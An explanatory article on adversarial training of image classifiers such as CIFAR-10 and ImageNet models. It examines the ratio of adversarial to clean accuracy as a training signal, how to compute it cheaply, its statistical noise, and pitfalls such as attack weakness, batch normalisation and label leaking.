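# The ratio of adversarial to clean accuracy during training as a signal of attack quality and model robustness

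## Adversarial training and the numbers it produces

Adversarial training makes a machine-learning classifier harder to fool. During training, an attack algorithm makes small changes to each input to cause a mistake, and the classifier is then adjusted towards the correct answer on the changed input. Each training step therefore provides a measure of the share of attacked inputs the classifier gets right. The accuracy ratio is this share divided by the share of unaltered inputs it gets right. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) reports both accuracies for trained models, measured on held-out images. Most of the evidence about monitoring such figures during training concerns measures closely related to the ratio, such as accuracy on attacked inputs alone.

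### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, including ships and frogs. Each picture is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so a classifier receives 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. Suppose the classifier correctly labels one picture as a ship, and an attacker may then change each number by up to 8. This limit is the perturbation budget, epsilon (ε). Researchers write it as 8/255 because software usually rescales pixel values to run from 0 to 1. A change of 8 is about 3% of the range. A person looking at the altered picture still sees a ship, but the classifier may well label it a frog.

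An input altered in this way to cause an error is called an adversarial example. According to NIST (2025), the US standards agency, the earliest known attacks of this kind date to 1988, and an effective way to generate adversarial examples for neural networks was discovered in 2013. In *Adversarial Training for Free!*, Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) trained a CIFAR-10 network without any special training against attacks. Its accuracy was 95.01% on unaltered images and 0.00% under a 20-step attack.

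*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes neural networks' vulnerability to adversarial examples to how close to linear the networks are. A linear unit multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker shifts every input by ε in the direction given by the sign of its weight, every shift raises the total, which grows by ε × m × n, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average size of a weight. For a CIFAR-10 image and a budget of 8/255, the increase is about 96 times m, although each input moves by only about 3% of its range. Goodfellow et al. changed the answer of GoogLeNet, a large image classifier, with a perturbation of 0.007 per value, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can hold.

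The budget is meant to limit an attacker to changes too small to matter, but it does this less well as it grows. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who can change each pixel by more than half its range can turn any picture uniformly grey, which defeats every classifier.

### The training objective and two ways of approximating it

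Ordinary training is a search for weights that give a low average loss, the loss being a number for how wrong the model's answer is. Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as the same search with an attacker inside it:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here θ is the model's weights, x an input, y its correct label, δ the perturbation and L the loss. The condition under the maximum keeps every entry of δ between −ε and ε. The inner problem is an attack, which searches for the allowed perturbation that most raises the loss for one input and the current weights. The outer problem is to find weights that make this worst loss low on average. If the worst loss on an input is low enough, no allowed perturbation changes the model's answer, so a good solution would amount to a guarantee, provided the attack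 actually finds the worst perturbation.

For a deep network nothing practical solves it exactly. The cheapest approximation is the fast gradient sign method, FGSM, which Goodfellow and colleagues proposed:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

For each pixel value, the gradient gives the direction in which a small change raises the loss. FGSM ignores the gradient's size and moves every value the full distance ε in that direction. For logistic regression, a linear model, the result is the worst case. In a deep network, the gradient changes as the picture changes, so a direction that raises the loss at x may no longer raise it by the end of the step.

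Projected gradient descent, PGD, takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient at each one:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

The step size is α. The projection Π clips any value more than ε from the original back to that limit. The attack usually starts from a random point within the budget. The suffix in a name like PGD-10 gives the number of steps. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of size 2 and a budget of 8, on the 0–255 scale. Seven such steps could move a value 14 from where it started, so clipping is needed to enforce the budget.

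Researchers disagree somewhat about how close PGD comes to the true maximum. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, but granted that isolated and much worse perturbations might exist. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) traced significant overestimates of robustness to PGD's fixed step size and the loss function it usually maximizes. Because an attack can at best find the worst perturbation, accuracy under an attack is never lower than accuracy under the worst perturbation on the same inputs.

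Adversarial training is called single-step when it uses FGSM or one of its variants, and multi-step when it uses PGD. Each attack step needs a forward pass, which computes the model's output, and a backward pass, which computes the gradient. Together, the two passes take about as much computation as an ordinary weight update. Shafahi and colleagues therefore estimate that K-step training takes roughly K + 1 times the computation of normal training, which is eight times for PGD-7 and twice for FGSM.

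The extra steps used to give a clear advantage, but they now add little over the best single-step methods. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, trained the same CIFAR-10 network with more than twenty methods for 100 epochs (passes through the training data) each. PGD training with averaged weights took 7,027 seconds and reached 82.36% accuracy on unaltered images and 50.49% under AutoAttack, a standard ensemble of four attacks for testing finished models. LIET, a refined single-step method, took 2,605 seconds and reached 80.68% and 49.99%. Plain FGSM training reached only 37.28% under AutoAttack.

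### One training step

Training runs through the data in small batches, which hold 128 images each in Pan and Yao's benchmark. *Fast Is Better Than Free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) gives the training loop in a few lines of pseudocode. One step, on a single batch, goes as follows.

1. Draw a batch of images with their correct labels.
2. Attack every image, using the gradients of the model with its current weights.
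3. Run the attacked batch through the model and compute the loss against the correct labels.
4. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to the weights, and update them.

The next batch then gets a new attack, computed on the slightly changed weights. Step 4 treats the perturbations as fixed, although they would change with the weights. Danskin's theorem implies that this still lowers the worst-case loss if the loss is smooth and the attack has found the true maximum. Neither condition holds for real networks. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged this but found that the loss on attacked training images still fell steadily.

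Training adversarial accuracy appears in step 3. It is the share of the adversarial examples generated for training that the current model classifies correctly. To compute the loss, the model scores every class for each attacked image, and the class with the highest score is its prediction. If 64 of the 128 predictions match the labels, the accuracy is 50%. Calculating it requires no new attack or further pass through the network, and many training scripts already print it.

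The count covers every image the attack produced, including those on which the attack failed. Kurakin and colleagues use the term "candidate adversarial image" because an attacked image might not fool any model. The count also measures the model before the update, on images from its own training set, under whichever attack the recipe prescribes.

Adversarial training methods differ in how much of each batch they attack. Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the loss on clean and on attacked inputs. Kurakin and colleagues, working on the much larger ImageNet dataset, replaced 16 of every 32 images with attacked versions. Mądry and colleagues replaced every image in the batch.

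### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and the ratio

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under the worst perturbation within the budget. Since nobody can check every perturbation within the budget for a large network, papers report accuracy under a particular attack and call that robust accuracy too. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026), for instance, defines robust accuracy as the percentage of test samples that a model classifies correctly under attack. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) credits Mądry and colleagues with popularising the term for accuracy under PGD with a fixed number of steps, and describes reporting it beside clean accuracy as standard practice. Below, robust accuracy means the worst case, which accuracy measured under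 an attack can overestimate but not underestimate.

The accuracy ratio is accuracy on adversarial examples divided by clean accuracy:

$$\text{accuracy ratio} = \frac{\text{accuracy on adversarial examples}}{\text{clean accuracy}}$$

The ratio of adversarial to clean accuracy has a definite value only for a stated model, attack and dataset. The figures that Mądry and colleagues published for one CIFAR-10 model, tested with a budget of 8, illustrate this. Dividing adversarial accuracy by clean accuracy gives the ratios.

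| Attack on the test images | Accuracy | Accuracy ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | – |
| FGSM | 56.1% | 0.64 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% | 0.57 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% | 0.52 |

The weights are the same in every row. Croce and Hein later reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' model to 44.04% with AutoAttack, so even the last row slightly overstates its robustness.

### Why a free signal is attractive

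Researchers would like to follow robust accuracy during training, but estimating it well takes a lot of computation. AutoAttack makes 19 gradient-based runs of 100 iterations each on an image that withstands them all, then up to 5,000 further queries. If a model withstands these runs on half of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, those images alone require 9.5 million gradient iterations. An epoch of seven-step training on the 50,000 training images takes about 400,000 forward-and-backward passes, so one full evaluation takes roughly as much computation as 24 epochs of training. Researchers limit this computation even for finished models. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), for example, gives AutoAttack results for a quarter of the test images, citing limited computing resources.

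The usual compromise is to run a weaker attack on a few held-out images. Pan and Yao set aside 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, keep the version of the model with the best PGD-10 accuracy on them, and run AutoAttack only at the end. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) also describes running plain PGD on validation images after each epoch to decide when to stop, and saving AutoAttack for the final models. The practice goes back to Goodfellow and colleagues, who used the error on attacked validation images to decide when to stop training because the clean error had gone flat.

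On CIFAR-10, such a check with ten steps on 1,000 images adds only 2 or 3% to the compute for an epoch of seven-step training. But it requires separate code and gives one figure per epoch, and it takes more compute with larger images, larger networks and longer attacks. Training adversarial accuracy can be recorded for every batch, nearly 400 times an epoch, with almost no extra compute.

### Two readings of the same number

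People read the ratio as a measure of either the attack or the model. When a model classifies nearly all attacked images correctly, the first reading is that the attack is too weak to teach it much, and the second is that the model has become robust. The first reading is a reason to strengthen the attack, since, according to NIST, stronger attacks in training produce more resilient models.

Results from finished models give some support to both. When the model is fixed and the attack varies, as in the table above, the ratio ranges from 0.64 to 0.52. It also changes when the attack is fixed and the model varies. Under PGD-20, the figures from Shafahi and colleagues give a ratio of 0 for the ordinarily trained network and 0.53 for one trained with seven-step PGD.

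Both the model and the attack change during training. The weights are updated at every step, and because the attack follows their gradients, its strength can change even when its settings do not. Adversarial accuracy during training is higher than accuracy under the worst perturbation, by an amount the training loop never measures. When the ratio rises, the model may have learned to withstand perturbations that used to fool it, or the attack may have stopped finding the ones that still would. The ratio is difficult to use because these two cases are hard to tell apart. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) describes an example of the second case, in which accuracy under PGD-10 on held-out images fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch of single-step training, while the model continued to resist the attack used for training.

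## How to compute the ratio, and what it costs

Each training batch provides adversarial accuracy without extra computation, but the ratio also requires clean accuracy, and training that uses only attacked images may never run the model on the originals. Most of the work in computing the ratio is measuring clean accuracy on the same images with little extra compute.

### The procedure

The loop below counts correct predictions on each batch with and without the attack, sums each count over a run of batches (the window), and divides the adversarial total by the clean total.

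```
A = C = N = 0
for each batch (x, y) in the window:
    x_adv = attack(model, x, y)
    adv_scores = model(x_adv)      # the loss needs these anyway
    clean_scores = model(x)        # the extra pass; no gradients
    A += count(argmax(adv_scores) == y)
    C += count(argmax(clean_scores) == y)
    N += size of batch
    update the weights using loss(adv_scores, y)
log A/N, C/N and A/C
```

Dividing total correct adversarial predictions by total correct clean predictions is safer than averaging one ratio per batch, because the ratio is undefined for any batch with no correct clean predictions. Early in training, a ten-class model may be right about 10% of the time, in which case nearly one in five batches of 16 clean images would have no correct predictions.

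Some training libraries let users add such code. *robustness.train module*, a documentation page for the robustness library, describes an optional user-supplied function that the training loop calls at every iteration with the model, the images and the labels. The function does not receive the model's predictions, so it would have to run the images through the model again. Editing the loop itself avoids this extra computation.

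### When the clean count is free

Some attacks start with a forward pass on the unaltered images, so the script can compute clean accuracy by keeping the predictions from that pass. The original FGSM does this because it takes its gradient at the clean image. So do multi-step attacks without a random start, such as the basic iterative method that Kurakin and colleagues tested. Their preferred training attack pushes each image towards the class with the lowest predicted probability, and finding that class also requires a pass on the clean image. If an attack uses a random start, its first pass is on the image plus noise, so the accuracy from that pass is not clean accuracy.

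Outputs already computed for the training loss can also be used to count correct predictions on clean images. When a batch mixes clean and attacked images, the clean outputs are available, but they belong to different images from the attacked ones. Goodfellow and colleagues' combined loss needs both the clean and adversarial outputs for each image. So does adversarial logit pairing, which *Addressing Neural Network Robustness with Mixup and Targeted Labeling Adversarial Training* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2020) describes as encouraging similar outputs for an adversarial example and its clean counterpart.

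In the common case of a randomly started attack on the whole batch, as in Mądry and colleagues' recipe, computing the ratio takes one more forward pass. A backward pass takes roughly as much compute as two forward passes, because it computes gradients for both the weights and the inputs of each layer. If a forward pass takes 1 unit of compute, each attack step takes 3 and the weight update another 3.

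| Training attack, with random start | Units per batch | Added by one forward pass |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 6 | 17% |
| PGD-7 | 24 | 4% |
| PGD-10 | 33 | 3% |

The percentages rise a little if the attack code skips the weight gradients, since an attack needs only the gradient for the input. An attack step then takes about 2 units, and the extra pass adds 20% to FGSM and 6% to PGD-7.

The extra time is small in absolute terms. Pan and Yao needed 1,902 seconds for 100 epochs of randomly started FGSM, so a sixth more would be about five minutes. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) published the code and training logs for *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* in a repository named *robust overfitting*. In one of their CIFAR-10 runs with PGD-10, a training epoch took about 277 seconds, and attacking the 10,000 test images took another 52. By the arithmetic above, the clean count accounts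 for about 8 of the 277 seconds.

### Choices that change the number

Both counts should cover the same images, but they don't in Kurakin and colleagues' mixed batches. Their method also draws a new perturbation budget for each training image, between 0 and 16 on the 0–255 scale. The resulting ratio averages over many budgets, so it is not directly comparable to a ratio measured at a budget of 8.

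The clean images should have the same augmentation as the attacked ones. Pan and Yao, for instance, pad each CIFAR-10 image by four pixels, crop it at random and apply horizontal flips. If the attack starts from the cropped image and the clean count uses the original, part of the gap between the two accuracies comes from the cropping. Mixup, which Laugros and colleagues use, blends two images and their labels, so the blended image has no single right answer. The script needs a rule for scoring these images, such as accepting the label with the larger weight, and has to apply it to both counts.

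The *robust overfitting* script for SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, counts correct predictions on the attacked images, updates the weights and only then runs the clean images. The clean count therefore comes from a model that has just trained on attacked versions of the same images, which should slightly raise clean accuracy and lower the ratio. Running the clean images before the update means both accuracies are measured with the same weights.

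Batch normalisation can have a much larger effect. Most image classifiers include it, and it rescales the values inside the network using a mean and a variance. In training mode these come from the current batch, and in evaluation mode from running averages collected during training. *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach* (2020) gives an extreme example from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. A network classified 7% of attacked images correctly with the running averages and 69% with statistics from a validation batch. Its running averages came from clean images, so the effect should be smaller in an adversarially trained network. Even so, the clean and adversarial counts clearly need the same mode.

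The attacked predictions usually come from the training pass, so the simplest choice is to use training mode for both clean and attacked predictions. However, every pass in training mode also updates the running averages. The SVHN script makes 13 forward passes per batch: ten attack steps, one check of the final loss, one pass for the weight update and one for the clean count. In PyTorch, which the script uses, each pass contributes a tenth of the new average by default. The clean pass comes last, so it supplies about 13% of the statistics that the model later uses in evaluation mode. Saving the averages before the clean pass and restoring them afterwards keeps the measurement from altering the model.

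Recipes also differ in whether they put the model in training or evaluation mode while generating the attack. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) reports that Rice and colleagues' code used training mode, while TRADES, a competing adversarial training method, used evaluation mode. If the attack is generated in evaluation mode but accuracy is measured in training mode, the attack was optimized against a slightly different function, which probably makes it a little weaker. Two training logs are comparable only if their mode settings match.

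### Attack success rate and other names for the ratio

Many papers report an attack success rate, the share of correctly classified inputs that the attack turns into errors. Sorting the images into four groups shows how this rate relates to the ratio.

| | Right when attacked | Wrong when attacked |
|---|---|---|
| **Right when clean** | p | q |
| **Wrong when clean** | s | t |

The clean count is p + q and the adversarial count is p + s. The success rate is q / (p + q). Therefore

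$$\text{accuracy ratio} = \frac{p+s}{p+q} = 1 - \text{attack success rate} + \frac{s}{p+q}$$

If every image the model gets right under attack was also right when clean, s is zero and the ratio equals one minus the attack's success rate. Suppose a model gets 102 of 128 images right when clean and 58 right under attack, so the ratio is 0.57. If s is zero, the attack succeeded on 44 of the 102, a rate of 43%. If 3 of the 58 were wrong when clean, the attack succeeded on 47 of the 102, a rate of 46%, but the ratio is still 0.57.

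An attack that pushes away from the true label seldom corrects a model's mistake. But Kurakin and colleagues also recommend a variant of FGSM that pushes away from the label the model predicts. On an image the model gets wrong, this variant pushes away from the wrong answer and may lead the model to the right one. The training loop already has both the clean and adversarial predictions, so it can count s directly without running the model again.

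Published success rates don't all use the same denominator. *RDI* (2025), which proposes another robustness measure, sets adversarial accuracy equal to one minus the success rate. This is correct if the success rate is the share of all images that the model gets wrong under attack, including those it also gets wrong without the attack. For a model with 80% clean and 45% adversarial accuracy, that success rate is 55%. If the denominator includes only images the model classifies correctly without the attack, and s = 0, the success rate is 44%.

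The ratio goes by several names. Laugros and colleagues call it a robustness score. *ARBiBench* (2023), a benchmark of networks whose weights take only two values, calls it normalized adversarial accuracy but shortens this to "accuracy" in its later sections, where readers could mistake it for ordinary accuracy. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Contrastive Learning Methods* (2023) uses a relative accuracy drop, which is one minus the ratio. The "robust ratio" in *Is it the model or the metric* (Lyu, Jin and Das, 2024) is a different quantity, the share of samples for which the model's output probability stays within a set bound when the input changes.

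### How many batches a reliable figure takes

A ratio from one batch is noisy. Take again a model with 80% clean and 45% adversarial accuracy, whose true ratio is 0.5625. A batch of 128 images contains about 102 that it gets right when clean. If the attack never repairs a mistake, the ratio is the share of those 102 that survive, and the usual formula for the standard error of a proportion applies. With r for the ratio, c for clean accuracy and n for the number of images:

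$$\text{SE} \approx \sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{n\,c}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.5625 \times 0.4375}{128 \times 0.8}} \approx 0.049$$

A move from 0.51 to 0.61 between two batches is therefore not unusual. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of images, so reducing it to 0.01 takes about 3,080 images, which is 24 batches or 6% of a CIFAR-10 epoch.

The ratio is noisier when the two accuracies are measured on different images, because an easy batch no longer raises both counts together. With 128 attacked images and 128 different clean images, the standard error at these accuracies is 0.060. With 16 of each, as in one of Kurakin and colleagues' batches, it is 0.17, which is too large for a single batch to be useful. But they trained on 50 machines at once, and pooling the counts from all of them would reduce the error to 0.024.

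Averaging over a whole CIFAR-10 epoch reduces the standard error to about 0.0025, but the weights change throughout the epoch, so the average doesn't describe any single model. This distorts the results most at the start of training. In Rice and colleagues' CIFAR-10 run, clean accuracy averaged 27.67% over the first training epoch, while the model at the end of that epoch scored 37.68% on the test images. Most of that difference is probably due to the average lagging behind the improving model. Averaging over 25 to 50 batches is a reasonable compromise for seeing changes within an epoch.

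Someone who needs only one value per epoch can avoid most of the extra computation. Running the clean pass on every tenth batch, and taking the adversarial count from the same batches, cuts the overhead for randomly started FGSM from 17% to under 2%. The 39 batches sampled per epoch still give a standard error of about 0.008.

### Ratio, difference or both accuracies

Kurakin and colleagues divided adversarial accuracy by clean accuracy so they could compare models of different widths. They varied Inception v3, an image classifier, from half to twice its normal width and tested the finished models on held-out images. Clean accuracy rose with width, so a wider model could get more attacked images right even if the attack did the same proportional damage. Dividing by clean accuracy corrects for that.

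Subtracting adversarial accuracy from clean accuracy can rank models differently than the ratio does. A fall from 90% to 60% and a fall from 60% to 30% are both 30 points, but the ratios are 0.67 and 0.50, because the first model lost a third of its accuracy and the second lost half. *CHAOS* (2025), a benchmark for models that read charts, combines the ratio and the drop into one score, which is also worse for the model with lower clean accuracy when the drops are equal.

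Neither the ratio nor the difference shows whether the model is accurate. Laugros and colleagues point out that a model which answers at random has the same accuracy on clean and altered images, and so has a ratio of 1. They therefore compare ratios only between models with similar clean accuracy. A milder version of this problem occurs during training. In the same run by Rice and colleagues, the training ratio was 0.71 in the first epoch, when the model got barely a quarter of clean images right, and 0.60 in the sixtieth, when it got 77% right. The ratio did not reach 0.71 again during the 110-epoch run.

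The ratio can mislead in the same way for fully trained models. The first two rows below come from Pan and Yao's CIFAR-10 results, with adversarial accuracy measured under AutoAttack. The last row shows a random guesser.

| Model | Clean | Adversarial | Ratio | Difference | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM training | 69.17% | 37.28% | 0.54 | 31.9 points | 48.4% |
| PGD training | 85.35% | 44.33% | 0.52 | 41.0 points | 58.4% |
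| Random guessing | 10% | 10% | 1.00 | 0 points | 10% |

The PGD-trained model is more accurate by 16 points on clean images and 7 under attack. Yet the ratio and the difference both rank the FGSM-trained model above it, and both rank random guessing highest. The ratio can also fall when both accuracies rise only slightly. When Pang and colleagues switched batch normalisation from training to evaluation mode during attack generation, a ResNet-18 network's clean accuracy rose from 82.52% to 83.48% and its PGD-10 accuracy from 53.58% to 53.64%, but the ratio fell from 0.649 to 0.643.

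*On Adversarial Robustness* (2020) proposes the harmonic mean of clean and adversarial accuracy as a combined score. It ranks the three rows sensibly because it is low whenever either accuracy is low, but it doesn't show how much of one was traded for the other. A model with 80% clean and 45% adversarial accuracy scores 57.6%, and so does one with 95% and 41.3%, although the second is easier to fool.

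Adversarial training also tends to lower clean accuracy, the ratio's denominator. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared published robust models with ordinarily trained ones. The 98 robust CIFAR-10 models with a budget of 8/255 averaged 87.49% clean and 53.44% robust accuracy, a ratio of 0.61. Ordinary networks of the same or similar design were about 7.6 points more accurate on clean images. Dividing by their clean accuracy instead would give 0.56, so part of the 0.61 comes from the robust models' lower clean accuracy. Bunzel reports the loss of clean accuracy and the robust accuracy separately, arguing that the trade-off has two dimensions.

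A training log should include both accuracies as well as the ratio, because the ratio can rise even when the model gets worse. For example, if clean accuracy falls from 80% to 70% while adversarial accuracy stays at 45%, the ratio rises from 0.56 to 0.64.

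## What a low, high or rising ratio can mean

Kurakin and colleagues used the ratio to test whether larger networks resist attacks better. They had already seen a deeper version of Inception v3 gain more from adversarial training than the standard one, but adding layers changed several things about the network at once. For a more controlled comparison, they changed only the network's width, which is the number of filters (pattern detectors) in each layer. At each width, they trained one model with adversarial training and one without, and tested both on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images.

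Without adversarial training, the ratio was highest at an intermediate model width. With adversarial training, the ratio under one-step attacks rose steadily with width and approached 1 at twice the normal width. Under multi-step attacks it also usually rose with width, but it didn't come close to 1 for any model. The widest models therefore looked almost perfectly robust when tested with one-step attacks, but clearly vulnerable when tested with multi-step attacks.

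Widening a network can lower the ratio even when the network classifies more attacked images correctly. In *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained CIFAR-10 networks with Mądry and colleagues' method and tested them with PGD-20. Making the network ten times wider raised accuracy under attack from 48.0% to 50.1%, but clean accuracy rose more, from 77.3% to 85.6%, so the ratio fell from 0.62 to 0.59.

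### One number, two unknowns

Wu and colleagues point out that an input is robust only if the model classifies it correctly and no allowed perturbation changes the prediction. The ratio under the worst perturbation is therefore the share of correctly classified inputs whose predictions are stable. A real attack finds only some of the perturbations that would change a prediction, so the measured ratio depends on both the model and the attack.

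*Bilateral Adversarial Training* (Wang and Zhang, 2018) shows how this can mislead. Wang and Zhang trained the same CIFAR-10 network with three one-step attacks, each with a random start and a budget of 8/255. The first was FGSM. The second pushed each image towards the wrong class with the highest predicted probability, and the third towards the one with the lowest. The table gives test accuracy under each model's own training attack and under a seven-step attack, with ratios in brackets.

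| Training attack | Clean | Own training attack | Seven-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 89.8% | 63.6% (0.71) | 46.4% (0.52) |
| Towards the most likely wrong class | 89.9% | 71.3% (0.79) | 46.8% (0.52) |
| Towards the least likely class | 91.4% | 76.4% (0.84) | 34.1% (0.37) |

The third column shows accuracy under each model's own training attack. A training loop measures the same thing, but on training images. The model trained on the least-likely-class attack looks best by this measure, but it does much worse than the other two under the seven-step attack. Wang and Zhang suggest that the least-likely-class attack is weak because a small change can rarely make an image resemble a very different class.

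Testing all three models with the same attack corrects the ranking, even if that attack is weak. Under the least-likely-class attack, the ratios are 0.89, 0.93 and 0.84, in table order, so the least robust model now comes last. When the attack is the same for every model, a higher ratio suggests a more robust model.

With the model fixed, a higher ratio means a weaker attack. On the same test images, the FGSM-trained model in the table has a ratio of 0.62 under plain FGSM and 0.71 under FGSM with a random start, because the random start makes a one-step attack less effective.

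Even with a fixed attack, the ratio can rise while the model gets worse. Wu and colleagues also trained networks with TRADES, which has a setting for how much weight to give stable predictions. Raising this setting from 6 to 21 on their narrowest network increased the PGD-20 ratio from 0.63 to 0.67, but clean accuracy fell from 76.3% to 69.0% and accuracy under attack fell from 47.8% to 46.3%.

During training, when the model and the attack change together, the ratio also tends to fall at first. Wu and colleagues found that the share of stable predictions gradually declined during training. They explained that an untrained network that gives every image the same label is perfectly stable, and that small perturbations can start to change its answers as it learns to distinguish classes. The fall from 0.71 to 0.60 in Rice and colleagues' training run fits this pattern, so an early decline does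 not by itself indicate a problem.

### Three parts of training adversarial accuracy

People usually want to know how robust the model will be on new images. Training adversarial accuracy differs from that figure for two reasons: the training attack may miss perturbations that would fool the model, and the model may be more robust on its training images than on others. Write A for training adversarial accuracy and R for robust accuracy, with a subscript for the data. Then

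$$A_{\text{train}} = R_{\text{new}} + \underbrace{(R_{\text{train}} - R_{\text{new}})}_{\text{generalisation gap}} + \underbrace{(A_{\text{train}} - R_{\text{train}})}_{\text{attack gap}}$$

The equation always holds because the two R_train terms cancel, but the training loop measures only the left-hand side. Suppose two models both have 80% clean accuracy and 60% adversarial accuracy on their training images, giving each a ratio of 0.75. The first model's 60% might consist of 45 points of robust accuracy on new images, a generalisation gap of 10 points and an attack gap of 5. The second model's 60% might consist entirely of the attack gap. The second model would then have no robustness, but the training log would contain the same three numbers for both models.

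**The attack gap** is accuracy under the attack used minus accuracy under the worst perturbation, on the same images. It cannot be negative, since no attack lowers accuracy more than the worst perturbation does. If a stronger attack lowers accuracy further on the same images, the gap is at least as large as that further drop. AutoAttack lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model about 6 points further than seven-step PGD did, so the attack gap for seven-step PGD was at least that large on the test images. It may have been larger, because AutoAttack can also miss perturbations that cause errors.

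**The generalisation gap** is robust accuracy on training data minus robust accuracy on new data. In *Fantastic Robustness Measures*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) trained 1,344 CIFAR-10 models with different architectures, training methods and other settings, and tested them with PGD-10. The gap ranged from 0 to 70 percentage points. Some models reached 100% robust accuracy on the training images, but none exceeded 65% on the test images. A training ratio near 1 may therefore be accurate for the training set but a poor guide to robustness on new images.

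Running the training attack on held-out images too gives an estimate of the generalisation gap, provided the attack is about equally effective on both sets. *Does simple trump complex?* runs this check on validation images after every epoch. This check does not reveal the attack gap, because an attack that has stopped working on training images will probably fail on validation images too.

A model usually has higher clean accuracy on its training images than on new ones, which lowers the training ratio for a given adversarial accuracy. If a model has 60% adversarial and 95% clean accuracy on training images, and 50% and 79% on validation images, both ratios are about 0.63, although its adversarial accuracy is 10 points lower on the validation images.

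### Why a ratio above 1 signals a fault

The budget limits how much an attack may change an image, but does not force it to change anything. The unaltered image is therefore always one of the images the attacker may choose. If a model classifies every allowed version correctly, it must classify the original correctly too. Writing C for clean accuracy on the same images,

$$R = \Pr\big[\text{correct for every } \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon\big] \;\le\; \Pr\big[\text{correct for } \delta = 0\big] = C$$

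The ratio under the worst perturbation, R/C, cannot exceed 1. If the measured accuracy A is higher than C, the attack gap is at least A − C, and the attacker would have done better by leaving every image unchanged. In terms of the four image groups defined earlier, a ratio above 1 means that s is greater than q, so the attack corrected more mistakes than it caused.

If the clean and adversarial counts of correct answers use the same images, the same weights and a model without randomness, even one extra correct answer under attack shows that the attack has missed an error. If the counts come from different images, a ratio slightly above 1 may be due to chance. A ratio above 1 can also come from a measurement mistake, such as using different batch-normalisation modes for the two counts.

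Published results for Sabre, a defence that processes each input before passing it to a classifier, included ratios above 1. On a dataset of spoken commands, its reported accuracy was 83.57% without an attack, 91.21% under FGSM and 95.68% under PGD-20, which gives ratios of 1.09 and 1.14. Carlini (2024) cited these figures as evidence of a faulty evaluation in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, and then found a bug. The test code replaced the gradient of the processing step with a crude estimate, although the real gradient was available. Changing one line reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from the high levels reported to 0% at a budget of 8/255.

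Sabre's developers revised the code several times. In the fourth version, PGD raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 100%. When Carlini reversed the direction of the attack's steps, accuracy fell to 4%. These were tests of finished models, but with the same kind of bug in its training loop, a model would learn from images that were hardly adversarial.

### Label leaking

A ratio above 1 can also occur when the code works as intended. Kurakin and colleagues trained Inception v3 on FGSM examples and tested it with FGSM on validation images. The model was more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones at every budget they tried. For comparison, they trained another model with a one-step attack towards the least likely class and tested it with that same attack. Budgets in the table are on the 0–255 scale, and the ratios are in brackets.

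| Training and test attack | Clean | Budget 2 | Budget 4 | Budget 8 | Budget 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 76.6% | 86.2% (1.13) | 87.6% (1.14) | 88.7% (1.16) | 87.0% (1.14) |
| One step towards the least likely class | 77.3% | 72.8% (0.94) | 73.1% (0.95) | 73.4% (0.95) | 72.0% (0.93) |

At a budget of 8, FGSM raised the model's accuracy by 12.1 points. On 50,000 images, that means it corrected about 6,050 more mistakes than it caused.

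Kurakin and colleagues called this effect label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute the gradient, so the pattern it adds to an image depends on that label. Because FGSM builds the pattern in one predictable step, a network can learn to recognise it and infer the label from it. This is an easy way to lower the training loss, but it does not help the network resist other perturbations. They count a label as leaked if the model correctly classifies an example made with the true label but misclassifies the corresponding example made without it.

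Labels can leak without pushing the ratio above 1. Kurakin and colleagues re-examined Goodfellow and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST classifier and found 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images at the worst budget. The attack caused more errors than the leak prevented, so accuracy was still lower on attacked images than on clean ones. Kurakin and colleagues suggest this is why nobody had noticed the effect.

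They proposed constructing the attack without the true label. For evaluation they recommended using the model's predicted label instead, and for training they preferred targeting the least likely class or a random one. They reported that the effect disappeared with attacks that did not use the true label. It also disappeared with multi-step attacks, presumably because these produce more varied patterns.

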